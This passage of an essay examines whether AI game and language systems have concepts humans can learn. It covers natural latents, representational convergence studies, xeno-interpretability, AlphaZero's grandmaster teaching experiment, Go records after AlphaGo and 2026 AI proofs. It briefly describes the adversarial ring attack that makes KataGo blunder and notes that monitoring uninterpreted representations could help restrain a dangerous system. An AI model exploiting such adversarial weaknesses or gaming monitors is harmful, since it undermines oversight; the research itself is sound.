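A drawer holds two kinds of coins. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Carol takes out a coin and flips it 100 times on Monday and 100 times on Tuesday. If you don't know which kind she has, Monday's flips help you a lot in predicting Tuesday's. Once you know, they don't help any further, so the kind of coin satisfies mediation. You can also almost certainly identify the kind from either day's flips alone, so it satisfies redundancy. By the theorem, any other variable that explains the same flips must also reveal the kind of coin.

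If the coins in the drawer can have any bias, neither the exact bias nor "lands mostly heads" is exactly a natural latent. The exact bias satisfies mediation, but we can estimate it only roughly from 100 flips. "Lands mostly heads" is usually easy to tell from either day's flips, but it doesn't satisfy mediation. Even if we know a coin lands mostly heads, we should expect about 90 heads on Tuesday if there were 90 on Monday, and about 60 if there were 60. Wentworth and Lorell, who discuss a similar coin, extend their theorem to variables that meet the conditions approximately, but they point out that some observations don't have even an approximate natural latent.

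Piece values may be close to a natural latent in chess. If White is a queen ahead, this shows in almost any later stretch of the game, so anyone who studies enough games will probably notice the queen's value. Subtler concepts may show up in less of the game. The theorem also doesn't apply to KataGo's rings, because the program and a human player make opposite predictions about them.

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests another way to tell which concepts are natural. A way of dividing up experience is good if describing the parts separately takes hardly more information than describing the whole. Hu points out that people on different continents independently arrived at something like the concept of water. But explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes much longer than translating the word for people who have. People don't share AlphaZero's experience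 of chess either, so its concepts might take a long time to explain even if they are natural in Hu's sense.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can also compare networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of a single reality.

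To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision network turns each picture into a list of activations, so one can find the ten pictures whose lists are closest to that of, for example, a lighthouse. A language model does the same with the captions, which gives the ten captions closest to the lighthouse's caption. If three items appear in both sets of ten, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The "mutual nearest-neighbour" score is the average over all the items. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision networks.

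They also reported convergence on measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size inflates these measures. A larger network usually produces longer lists of activations, and with only 1,024 items, long lists resemble each other somewhat by chance. A larger network also has more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a lucky match.

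Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best match. They did this many times to find the score that chance alone would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. They set this threshold to zero and rescaled the rest. If the threshold is 0.25 and the real score is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

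Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, a common global measure of similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language model's quality. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they no longer saw a steady increase in similarity with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The networks agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

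Even this weaker agreement depends on how finely it is measured. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour test with about a million items instead of 1,024, and the link between agreement and the language model's ability became much weaker. This may be because two networks can agree on a small collection with few lighthouses by placing a lighthouse near other seaside buildings, while in a large collection with hundreds of lighthouses they have to agree on which ten are most like it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the link holds for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision network and a language model still agree much less than two networks of the same kind.

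Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange standards of agreement in a hierarchy. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest standard, but the evidence for it comes from near the weakest. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives theoretical support for the stronger claim. It proves that, for one family of training methods, two networks will arrive at the same representation up to a rotation if their data depict the same world and their training examples link the same states of that world. These conditions are demanding, which would explain why real networks agree only in part.

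Similarity matters for concepts because people often classify a new thing by what it resembles. But two minds can agree on which things are similar and still put the boundaries between categories in different places, or draw different conclusions from those categories. These networks also learned from people's photographs and sentences, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system trained without human examples. AlphaZero's two training runs are better evidence, though they had the same design and the same rules.

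### Can counting show that machines have alien concepts?

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a model's categories can diverge from ours. They use "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They write about language models but say the problem applies to other networks too.

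They begin with a counting argument:

1. A property of a network's internal states is any set of those states. The network has the property whenever it is in one of them.
2. Every human description, in words, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. There are infinitely many such strings, but one could put them in a numbered list.
3. If there are infinitely many internal states, there are too many sets of states to put in a numbered list, as the mathematician Georg Cantor proved.
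4. So some properties have no description.

A real computer has only finitely many states, so step 3 doesn't apply to it. Pierucci and colleagues therefore add a finite version. A system with N states has 2ᴺ properties, because a property is a set of states and each state is either in the set or out of it. Ann's eight tiles allow 2⁸ = 256 groups, and 300 states give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ properties, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. One could describe each property by listing its states, but for a real network most of the lists would be far too long to write down.

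The argument is valid, but it concerns the properties a network could have, not the ones it uses. A thermostat that can register 300 different temperatures has 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible properties, and it uses one of them, "too cold". The same calculation applies to human brains, and nobody takes this to show that we have concepts we can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of the properties they count are arbitrary, and that experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use any that lie beyond human concepts.

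The infinite version has another problem. A trained network consists of a finite list of weights and a finite program for running it, so any property it computes has a finite description, namely the relevant part of the network. Such a property therefore can't be among the indescribable ones in step 4. The description might still be millions of numbers long, and then it would be of no more use to a chess player than Ann's list was to Ann. The length of the shortest useful explanation depends on the particular concept, and we can't determine it by counting possible properties.

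### Looking where the labels are

Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument about method. Most researchers start with a human concept, such as truth or refusal, and look for it in the network. Finding it shows that the network has some human concepts, but not what else it has. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. Perhaps interpretability researchers have found few alien concepts because their methods were built to find familiar ones.

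This applies directly to the study of AlphaZero, where every probe began with a formula that a person had written. The method isn't rigged, since the probes for random numbers found nothing and some of those for pawn concepts did badly. But it measures how many of our concepts the network has, and not how many of its concepts are ours. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method without labels, which splits the activations into recurring patterns. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some of these may be concepts that no player has, and others may be familiar ones in an unfamiliar form. (Schut and colleagues also did without human labels when they looked for concepts to teach to grandmasters.)

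Researchers who search without labels have to distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Locating it means identifying where it is in the network, detecting it reliably, and showing that changing it has predictable effects, while interpreting it means working out what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can locate a representation without interpreting it, and that developers could use located representations to monitor and restrain a dangerous system before they understood it.

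KataGo provides a partial example. Wang and colleagues compared its activations on a position containing a ring with those on a position where changing one stone had broken the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. Training against the attack changed the same units. This made them a promising place to look, but the researchers hadn't shown that these units caused the blunder and didn't know what the units computed.

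Pierucci and colleagues' own examples are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. In all three, roughly, something turns out differently from what one expected, but the model might be tracking something more precise.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a xeno-representation should be stable, should affect what the model does, and should resist attempts to interpret it. The last criterion is a weak test, because people may not have tried for long enough. After 29 readings, Wiser would have had to say that the tables from Florence resisted interpretation. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that such representations must stay unknowable, and they hope people will eventually understand some of them. Their term, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "alien concepts",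 could therefore cover both concepts that people haven't learned yet and concepts that nobody could ever learn. Only the second kind would be a problem for Explanatory Optimism.

### When machines agree with each other

Even complete convergence among machines wouldn't show that they converge with us. Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could independently arrive at the same distinction without anyone being able to say what it is. The Platonic studies can't rule this out because they compare networks with other networks.

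The ring attack shows something similar on a small scale. Wang and colleagues' program trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who learned the attack used it to beat both, as well as FineArt and Sai. The programs have similar designs, so the shared weakness may come from their design rather than from Go itself. Still, a researcher who only compared the five programs with each other could have mistaken their agreement about rings for evidence that they were right.

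## Did grandmasters learn new concepts from AlphaZero?

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts without using human labels, discarded those that seemed unteachable or already familiar, and tried to teach 13 of the rest to four of the world's best chess players. They described the experiment in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published a revised version in a journal in 2025.

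The players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before their lesson and in 24 of 51 new ones afterwards. They probably learned something, but it is harder to tell whether they learned the concepts that Schut and colleagues had found in the network.

### Chosen and rejected lines

AlphaZero picks its moves by combining a network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search plays out many continuations, runs the network on the resulting positions, and chooses the most promising line. Schut and colleagues used the search's record of the lines it explored and dropped to look for the concepts behind AlphaZero's plans.

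In one example, White's queen and rooks threaten a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes a long time and gives Black a chance to improve his position, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. If a concept lies behind this plan, it should be more strongly present in the positions along the chosen sequence of moves than in those along a rejected one.

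Schut and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem:

- Minimise ‖v‖₁
- subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ T̃

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺(t) is the list of activations in one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list of that layer's activations after t moves of a rejected line that branches off at move j. The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations that measures how strongly the concept is present. Each condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as a rejected line at the same depth. T is the length of the lines, and T̃ is the latest branching point, normally five moves before the end. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

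The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in v. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector relies on few activations. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) on the chosen line and (0.3, 0.6, 0.5) on the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the lines 0.9 and 0.3, so it prefers the right one. The vector (1, −1, 0) also does, but its entries have a total size of 2 instead of 1, so the method favours the simpler vector. (Taken literally, the problem has a useless solution, a vector of zeros, which scores every line 0. A working version has to exclude it, for instance by demanding that the chosen line win by some margin.)

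The real layer has 16,384 activations, and a few lines of play impose comparatively few conditions on them. Some vector will nearly always meet those conditions, even if there was no concept behind the move, so a vector found this way is only a candidate concept.

Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, describes tests of the method on concepts that people already have. Vectors derived from labelled examples met the conditions in 99 per cent of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92 per cent for strategic themes, and 76 per cent for concepts built into Stockfish. Ten examples were often enough to find a good vector for a piece. Shifting the network's activations along the vector for a strategic theme also helped it solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses such directions. The method can therefore recover a concept known to be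 in the network, but when nobody knows what to expect, it could still return a vector that represents no particular concept.

### Where to look for something new

Schut needed positions where an unfamiliar concept might decide the move. She and her colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a wide range of openings, then compared two versions from late in its training, 75 rating points apart. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions ranked different moves first and the difference mattered by the stronger version's evaluation. Both versions played better than any person, so the difference between them was unlikely to be something a beginner knows.

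The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. For each set of positions, they computed the rank of the lists of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the lists vary. The lists (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) have rank 1 because they are all multiples of (1, 2). Adding (1, 0) raises the rank to 2.

| Positions from | Board input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
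|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than the human games, or about 5 per cent. The boards themselves are no more varied by this measure, so they don't explain the difference. Schut and colleagues take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

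The comparison of ranks is weak evidence for that. The rank counts every direction along which the activations vary, even if they vary only slightly or the network doesn't use that direction. AlphaZero's network was also trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may simply register finer differences between familiar kinds of position. The comparison is more useful for deciding which layers to search, and Schut and colleagues chose layers 19 and 23. Lomasov and colleagues found that deeper layers matched human concepts less well, with detection accuracy falling from up to 85 per cent to between 50 and 65 per cent, which offers some independent support for searching late in a network.

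### The two filters

Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil to find out which vectors were worth teaching. For each concept, they picked the latest saved version whose top move matched the finished program's in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. They then trained it on other positions that illustrated the concept, adjusting its weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the finished program's, and tested it again. For comparison, they trained other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

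This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples brought the student network to a level that had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play.

The pupils that studied a concept also improved more on random positions than the pupils that studied random positions. The examples were evidently good chess lessons in general, which makes them more useful to a player. But it also means that better play after the lesson doesn't prove that the pupil learned one particular concept.

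The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took the main directions of variation in the activations for human games, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on, and the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games, u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on. They tried to rebuild each concept vector v from the first k directions of each set:

Novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

Each half of the formula measures the error in the best possible reconstruction of v. The score is positive if AlphaZero's games reconstruct v better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

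This filter measures what appears in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters may know many ideas that they seldom play. A player may understand an idea and still avoid it because she can't calculate the consequences in the time she has. Schut and colleagues recognise that novelty is partly subjective. They say that one of their concepts could be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece, and still apply them in a new way.

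### Four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games closely for the earlier work on human concepts, so at least one of the players already knew its style.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

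1. The player chose a move in each puzzle and wrote down his or her thoughts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles again, now with the lines that AlphaZero's search had preferred.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each player saw 24 to 32 different puzzles, or 36 to 48 counting those from the first phase twice. The puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson. Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words.

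The preprint reported the results as percentages, and the published version gives the numbers of puzzles:

| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The last player's result is probably a misprint. The preprint gave 44 per cent, which fits 7 of 16, and so does the gain of 6 points printed in the published version.)

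No two players had the same set of concepts, so the study in effect tested each of its 13 concepts on one person. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the average at best between two and three standard errors above zero, which is some evidence of a real improvement. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero and practically rule out luck, but their own counts don't allow an error that small.

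Player 1 accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved, but started with a score of zero, which could not have fallen. The other three players went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that could plausibly be due to luck. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

### A bishop's detour

For one concept, a grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in four puzzles before the lesson and two out of four afterwards. In one of the earlier puzzles, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square near the centre, but AlphaZero put it on g5. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3.

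White and Black have each used an extra move, so the position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is now on h6. Black's king is about to take shelter behind that pawn, which protects it less well one square further forward.

Four moves after the bishop's detour, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop in AlphaZero's line. By the piece values beginners learn, that trades nine points for six. White nevertheless comes out better with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

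Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move and, five moves later, offers a pawn from in front of its own king to open the position. Players learn to keep those pawns where they are. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster understood the plan and could explain the queen move's purpose, but called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe what the two puzzles have in common roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They add that it may not be obvious why the two puzzles share a concept. They also mapped how the concept's vector relates to those of known concepts, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player can't learn from any of this where the concept stops applying. "Prepare quietly, then sacrifice something"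 fits both puzzles, but it may match AlphaZero's concept only as well as "heavy tiles" matched Ben's.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a more basic doubt about the bishop puzzle. Strong players already know that one can provoke a weakness. The grandmaster may have thought of g5 and missed the queen sacrifice that makes it work. In that case, the grandmaster had the concept but failed to calculate the line, like Edward's child, who knew what checkmate was but couldn't follow a long one.

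A dozen or so examples can't have made anybody better at calculating, though they might change which lines a player bothers to calculate. Schut and colleagues think that people come to a position with firm expectations about which ideas matter in it, while AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player who has learned to look one move beyond the loss of a queen has learned something useful about chess. The puzzle scores can't show whether that is a new concept or a new way of using old ones, which is the question Carey and Fodor disagree about.

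### Puzzles that the lesson didn't help with

On five of the 13 concepts, the players did no better after the lesson. This is weak evidence that people can't learn these five, because there were only four puzzles before the lesson and four after. Missing one more puzzle was enough to lower a player's score, and some puzzles were probably harder than others.

The players' comments suggest another reason. Schut and colleagues noted in the preprint that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, possibly because they were overthinking. Suppose a player writes that a quiet queen move looks interesting, then decides after some thought that Black has a good reply and captures a pawn instead. She gets no credit, just like someone who never noticed the queen move. But she recognised a case where the idea might apply, which is a large part of having the concept, and then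 misjudged whether it works.

The scoring can also underrate players, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and a player who found an equally good move got no credit. Schut and colleagues point out that people and AlphaZero have slightly different aims, since a human player may reasonably choose a plan that is hard for a tired opponent to meet. Agreement with AlphaZero is the right measure of whether a player has learned its concept, but a poor measure of whether she plays better chess. The study didn't follow the players' tournament results.

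### What else could have raised the scores?

The puzzles came from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, so the obvious move was usually wrong, whichever concept a puzzle illustrated. A player could notice this pattern after seeing a dozen solutions.

Learning only to avoid natural moves could explain most of Player 1's score. Suppose someone plays the most natural move in all 12 puzzles, gets none right, and learns from the lesson only that natural moves don't work here. If each new puzzle offers three other plausible moves and she picks one at random, she should get about four of 12 right. Player 1 got five right.

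Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive ideas. They reply that top players do this all the time when they analyse, so the hint would help them less than it would help weaker players. That is a fair point about analysis in general, but it doesn't show how often these players expected a puzzle's answer to be a quiet retreat before they had seen a dozen answers.

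A comparison group would have helped to show whether the grandmasters learned the concepts. Some players could have spent the same time on random positions from AlphaZero's games, or on puzzles for another concept, and then taken the same final test. Schut and colleagues used this kind of control when they taught neural networks, and found that lessons on one concept also improve play in general. They used no such control with the grandmasters, in either the preprint or the published version.

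In an experiment on a simpler task, a control group made it possible to tell how much of people's agreement with machines came from learning from them. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compared populations that included machine players people could learn from with populations made up only of people. At the start, people in both kinds of population made the machine's moves about equally often. In the next generation, which learned from the machines, the odds that a person's move matched the machine's were about three times as high as in the all-human populations. Three generations later, they were still nearly twice as high. However, one participant discovered the best strategy independently, and that person and later participants also played more like the machine.

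The choice of concepts limits the result in another way. Improvement on eight concepts out of 13 doesn't mean that people could learn about 60 per cent of what AlphaZero knows. The 13 came from the small fraction that had already proved teachable to a weaker network. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could ever learn, as Nagel and McGinn would allow, many of them may be among the 97.6 per cent that the filter threw out. (So, no doubt, are a great many vectors that stood for nothing.)

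### Faithful acquisition

Someone who has faithfully learned a concept sorts new cases the same way as whoever they learned it from, draws the same inferences and predicts the effect of changes. The final test used positions the players had never seen, so it tested more than memory. But the players had to find a move rather than decide whether the concept applied, and it applied in every puzzle, so a player who saw it everywhere would lose no marks. A better test would also include positions where the natural move is best, because a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do badly on them.

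*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this. Let f be a function that gives the machine's answer for any case, such as whether a concept is present in a position. The learner predicts the answer for new positions, and the researchers compare her predictions with f. In AlphaZero's case, they could compute f from the concept vector and the search. A learner who agrees with f on positions chosen to separate AlphaZero's concept from likely distortions of it would properly pass the first of the three tests.

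The evidence on inferences consists of the players' comments. One grandmaster explained that the queen move in the second puzzle stops a black knight, protects a pawn and prepares the later sacrifice. These conclusions are sensible, but the explanation included AlphaZero's own line, so it shows only that the player could follow the reasoning, not that the player could have produced it. Asking the players to predict AlphaZero's next few moves in a new position would have tested this more directly.

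Nobody tested the players on altered versions of the puzzles. One such test would put the black pawn back on h7 in the bishop puzzle and ask whether White can still give up the queen. A player who understood why the bishop went to g5 would say no, while one who had learned only that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice queens might say yes. The second player would score as well as the first in the published results until a position made that sacrifice a mistake.

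The study also doesn't show how long the learning lasts or whether players can use it under time pressure. They had plenty of time for each puzzle, and even science professors are slower when a scientific truth conflicts with an everyday belief. In a fast game, players may well fall back on their older principles about queens and king safety.

### The zone of proximal development

Schut and colleagues chose champions because they thought only players at the limit of human knowledge might be close enough to AlphaZero's concepts to learn them. They described this using the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which contains what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from somebody more capable. For example, a child who can't finish a jigsaw puzzle might manage it if an adult suggests starting with the edges. Vygotsky thought people learn best from tasks in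 this zone, because easier tasks teach them little and harder ones are too difficult even with help.

The idea explains why the same 12 puzzles might be a good lesson for a grandmaster and a waste of time for a club player. It doesn't predict much by itself, since we find out that a task was in somebody's zone by seeing her manage it with help. If a player doesn't improve, the concept may have been out of reach, or the help may have been bad.

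The players saw only AlphaZero's lines, with no explanation and nobody to ask. Schut and colleagues chose this format to avoid the risk of giving a false explanation, and because chess players are used to learning from solved puzzles. But with a better teacher, players might well learn the five concepts on which they failed to improve.

The teachability filter has a related weakness. It tests whether an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn a concept, but that version has the same architecture as its teacher and learned from the same kind of self-play. It may already compute most of what the concept requires and need only a small adjustment. A grandmaster has neither that architecture nor that training, so she may find a concept hard even if the earlier version learned it in 50 rounds. She may also have chess knowledge that the earlier version lacks, so the filter could have discarded concepts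 she would have learned easily.

Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them play their own moves against AlphaZero to see its replies. In the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster could have tried the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7 and watched it fail. Kim and colleagues describe a hypothetical version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It would question a player to find out what she already understands, then design puzzles just beyond that point and answer her questions. But they warn that models often have little insight into why they behave as they do. Such a tutor might therefore give a clear explanation, suited to the player's level, that has little to do with how the network found the move.

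## Have players and mathematicians taken up AI ideas in practice?

Each grandmaster in Schut's experiment saw only a few dozen puzzles, whereas professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs for years. Records of professional games go back decades before those programs, so we can check whether professionals now play differently.

### Move 37

Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo easily in March 2016. In *8 years later*, he recalls thinking the match was a casual experiment. He won one of the five games.

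On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit. They often play it one line closer to the edge, but they avoided it on the fifth line. According to *The move that taught a machine to dream*, they considered a stone there too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence, and the chance of a human playing the move was one in 10,000. AlphaGo selected the move through search despite that estimate, which came from its own network for predicting human moves.

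A contributor to the forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that the commentator Michael Redmond automatically moved the stone to where he "knew" it should be.

Players can now explain that the move gives White territory along the side and Black strength facing the centre. They already knew about this trade in 2015, but thought it was bad for Black. They now value it differently, largely because stronger programs rate it differently. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis published by the Go site AI Sensei, KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This is good evidence that AlphaGo was right, but players can't use it to judge positions in other games.

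The person who started the forum discussion wanted to be able to tell whether an unfamiliar board offered a move like move 37, point to the spot and explain why. This test would include boards where the idea doesn't apply, unlike the grandmasters' final puzzles. One reply suggests that understanding move 37 takes extensive search. If so, the move may rest on a long calculation that came out in Black's favour rather than on a general pattern that people could learn.

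### What the Go records show

In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. If the program gives its choice a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's move 52 per cent, the professional has given up three percentage points. The comparison used 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, about 10,000 for each move.

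Professional players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

Scientific American reports that Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' sequences. The researchers found that memorisation would not completely account for the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the increase in new moves.

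This is encouraging, but a move that is new to the record may still have been copied from a program. A professional could find a surprising move while analysing with a program at home and play it the next day. The choice of program used to score the moves also matters, because players train with similar programs. If the scoring program misjudges some kind of position, as KataGo misjudged rings, players who have picked up its mistake will get better scores.

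An earlier study by Shin, Jin Kim and Minkyung Kim (2021) found that professionals' decisions improved only after open programs such as Leela Zero let them see the evaluations and continuations behind a move, not when they could first watch AlphaGo's moves. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Sukwoong Choi, Hyo Kang and colleagues, examined about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the release of such a program. The gains were largest early in the game and among younger players, and players' choices came to agree more with the program's.

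So seeing a superhuman program's games was probably not enough. But Leela Zero both showed players its calculations and let them explore any position and test their own ideas, and we can't tell from these studies which of the two helped. The gains early in the game are also ambiguous, because openings are the easiest part of a game to memorise but also the part where calculation helps least and judgement matters most.

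### Copying a move without its concept

Go teachers long advised against invading a corner early at the 3-3 point, because the invader gets a small territory while the opponent gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Professionals took up the early invasion after AlphaGo's successors began to play it. A player can copy the invasion because the program would play it, then play the next dozen moves from memory. But a player who understands the concept behind it can judge how much the wall is worth on a particular board, and will stay out of the corner if the wall would work well with the opponent's other stones.

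Game records could help distinguish these players. One could look at how well they play just after an opponent leaves the usual sequence, when memory no longer helps, and at who invades in positions where strong programs reject the invasion. Moves that differ from the program's first choice but are just as good would also be useful, because a player can't have found them by copying that choice. Average move quality over a whole game mixes all of these together.

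The evidence from chess is more anecdotal. Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero had developed new ideas as well as familiar ones. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reports that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called the program an inspiration for his transformation as a player. That sounds as if he learned more than moves to memorise. The newsletter item *Chess* reports that Kramnik and others have seen strategies learned from computers come to dominate human play, but we would see the same thing if everyone had memorised the same analysis.

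Kramnik and DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess under changed rules to explore new forms of the game. One version, for instance, had no castling, the move that brings the king to safety behind its pawns. Changing the rules would also be a good way to test whether a player has learned AlphaZero's concepts. Memorised openings are nearly useless under new rules, but a player who has really learned how AlphaZero weighs an attack against material should still make judgements that agree with those of a version trained on those rules.

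### Were there new concepts in the proofs?

AI systems proved many famous conjectures in 2026. These systems learned from human texts, so mathematics is a weaker test than Go or chess. But mathematicians can read a proof and say what is new to them.

One of the conjectures concerns tables of numbers. If the rows of a small table are (a, b) and (c, d), its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables also differ only in their signs. Computers can find the determinant quickly even for very large tables, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably quick method exists for the permanent, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it on 23 November 2026.

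Anthropic's proof shows that, for large n, computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, where c is a positive constant. Since nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), this bound eventually exceeds nᵏ for any fixed k, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the method in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof adapts a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about rank and the other by diagonalisation, which goes back to Cantor. A day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both companies' proofs seemed to use some highly nontrivial "compression" followed by diagonalisation, "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the approach researchers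 had developed specifically to compare permanents with determinants.

So experts could recognise much of the method within a day. If the proofs contain a new concept, it is probably in the compression step. Otherwise, the new part is the combination of known ideas. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, implying that most mathematicians do the same. The joke is fair, because a combination that nobody found for 47 years is a discovery, whether or not it counts as a new concept.

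Fortnow adds that the proof doesn't supply a technique for P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, for now, the result interests mostly complexity theorists.

### "Alien craziness"

Dana Moshkovitz had spent many years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is hard to compute an approximation even slightly better than the standard method gives. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him on her first night of reading the proof.

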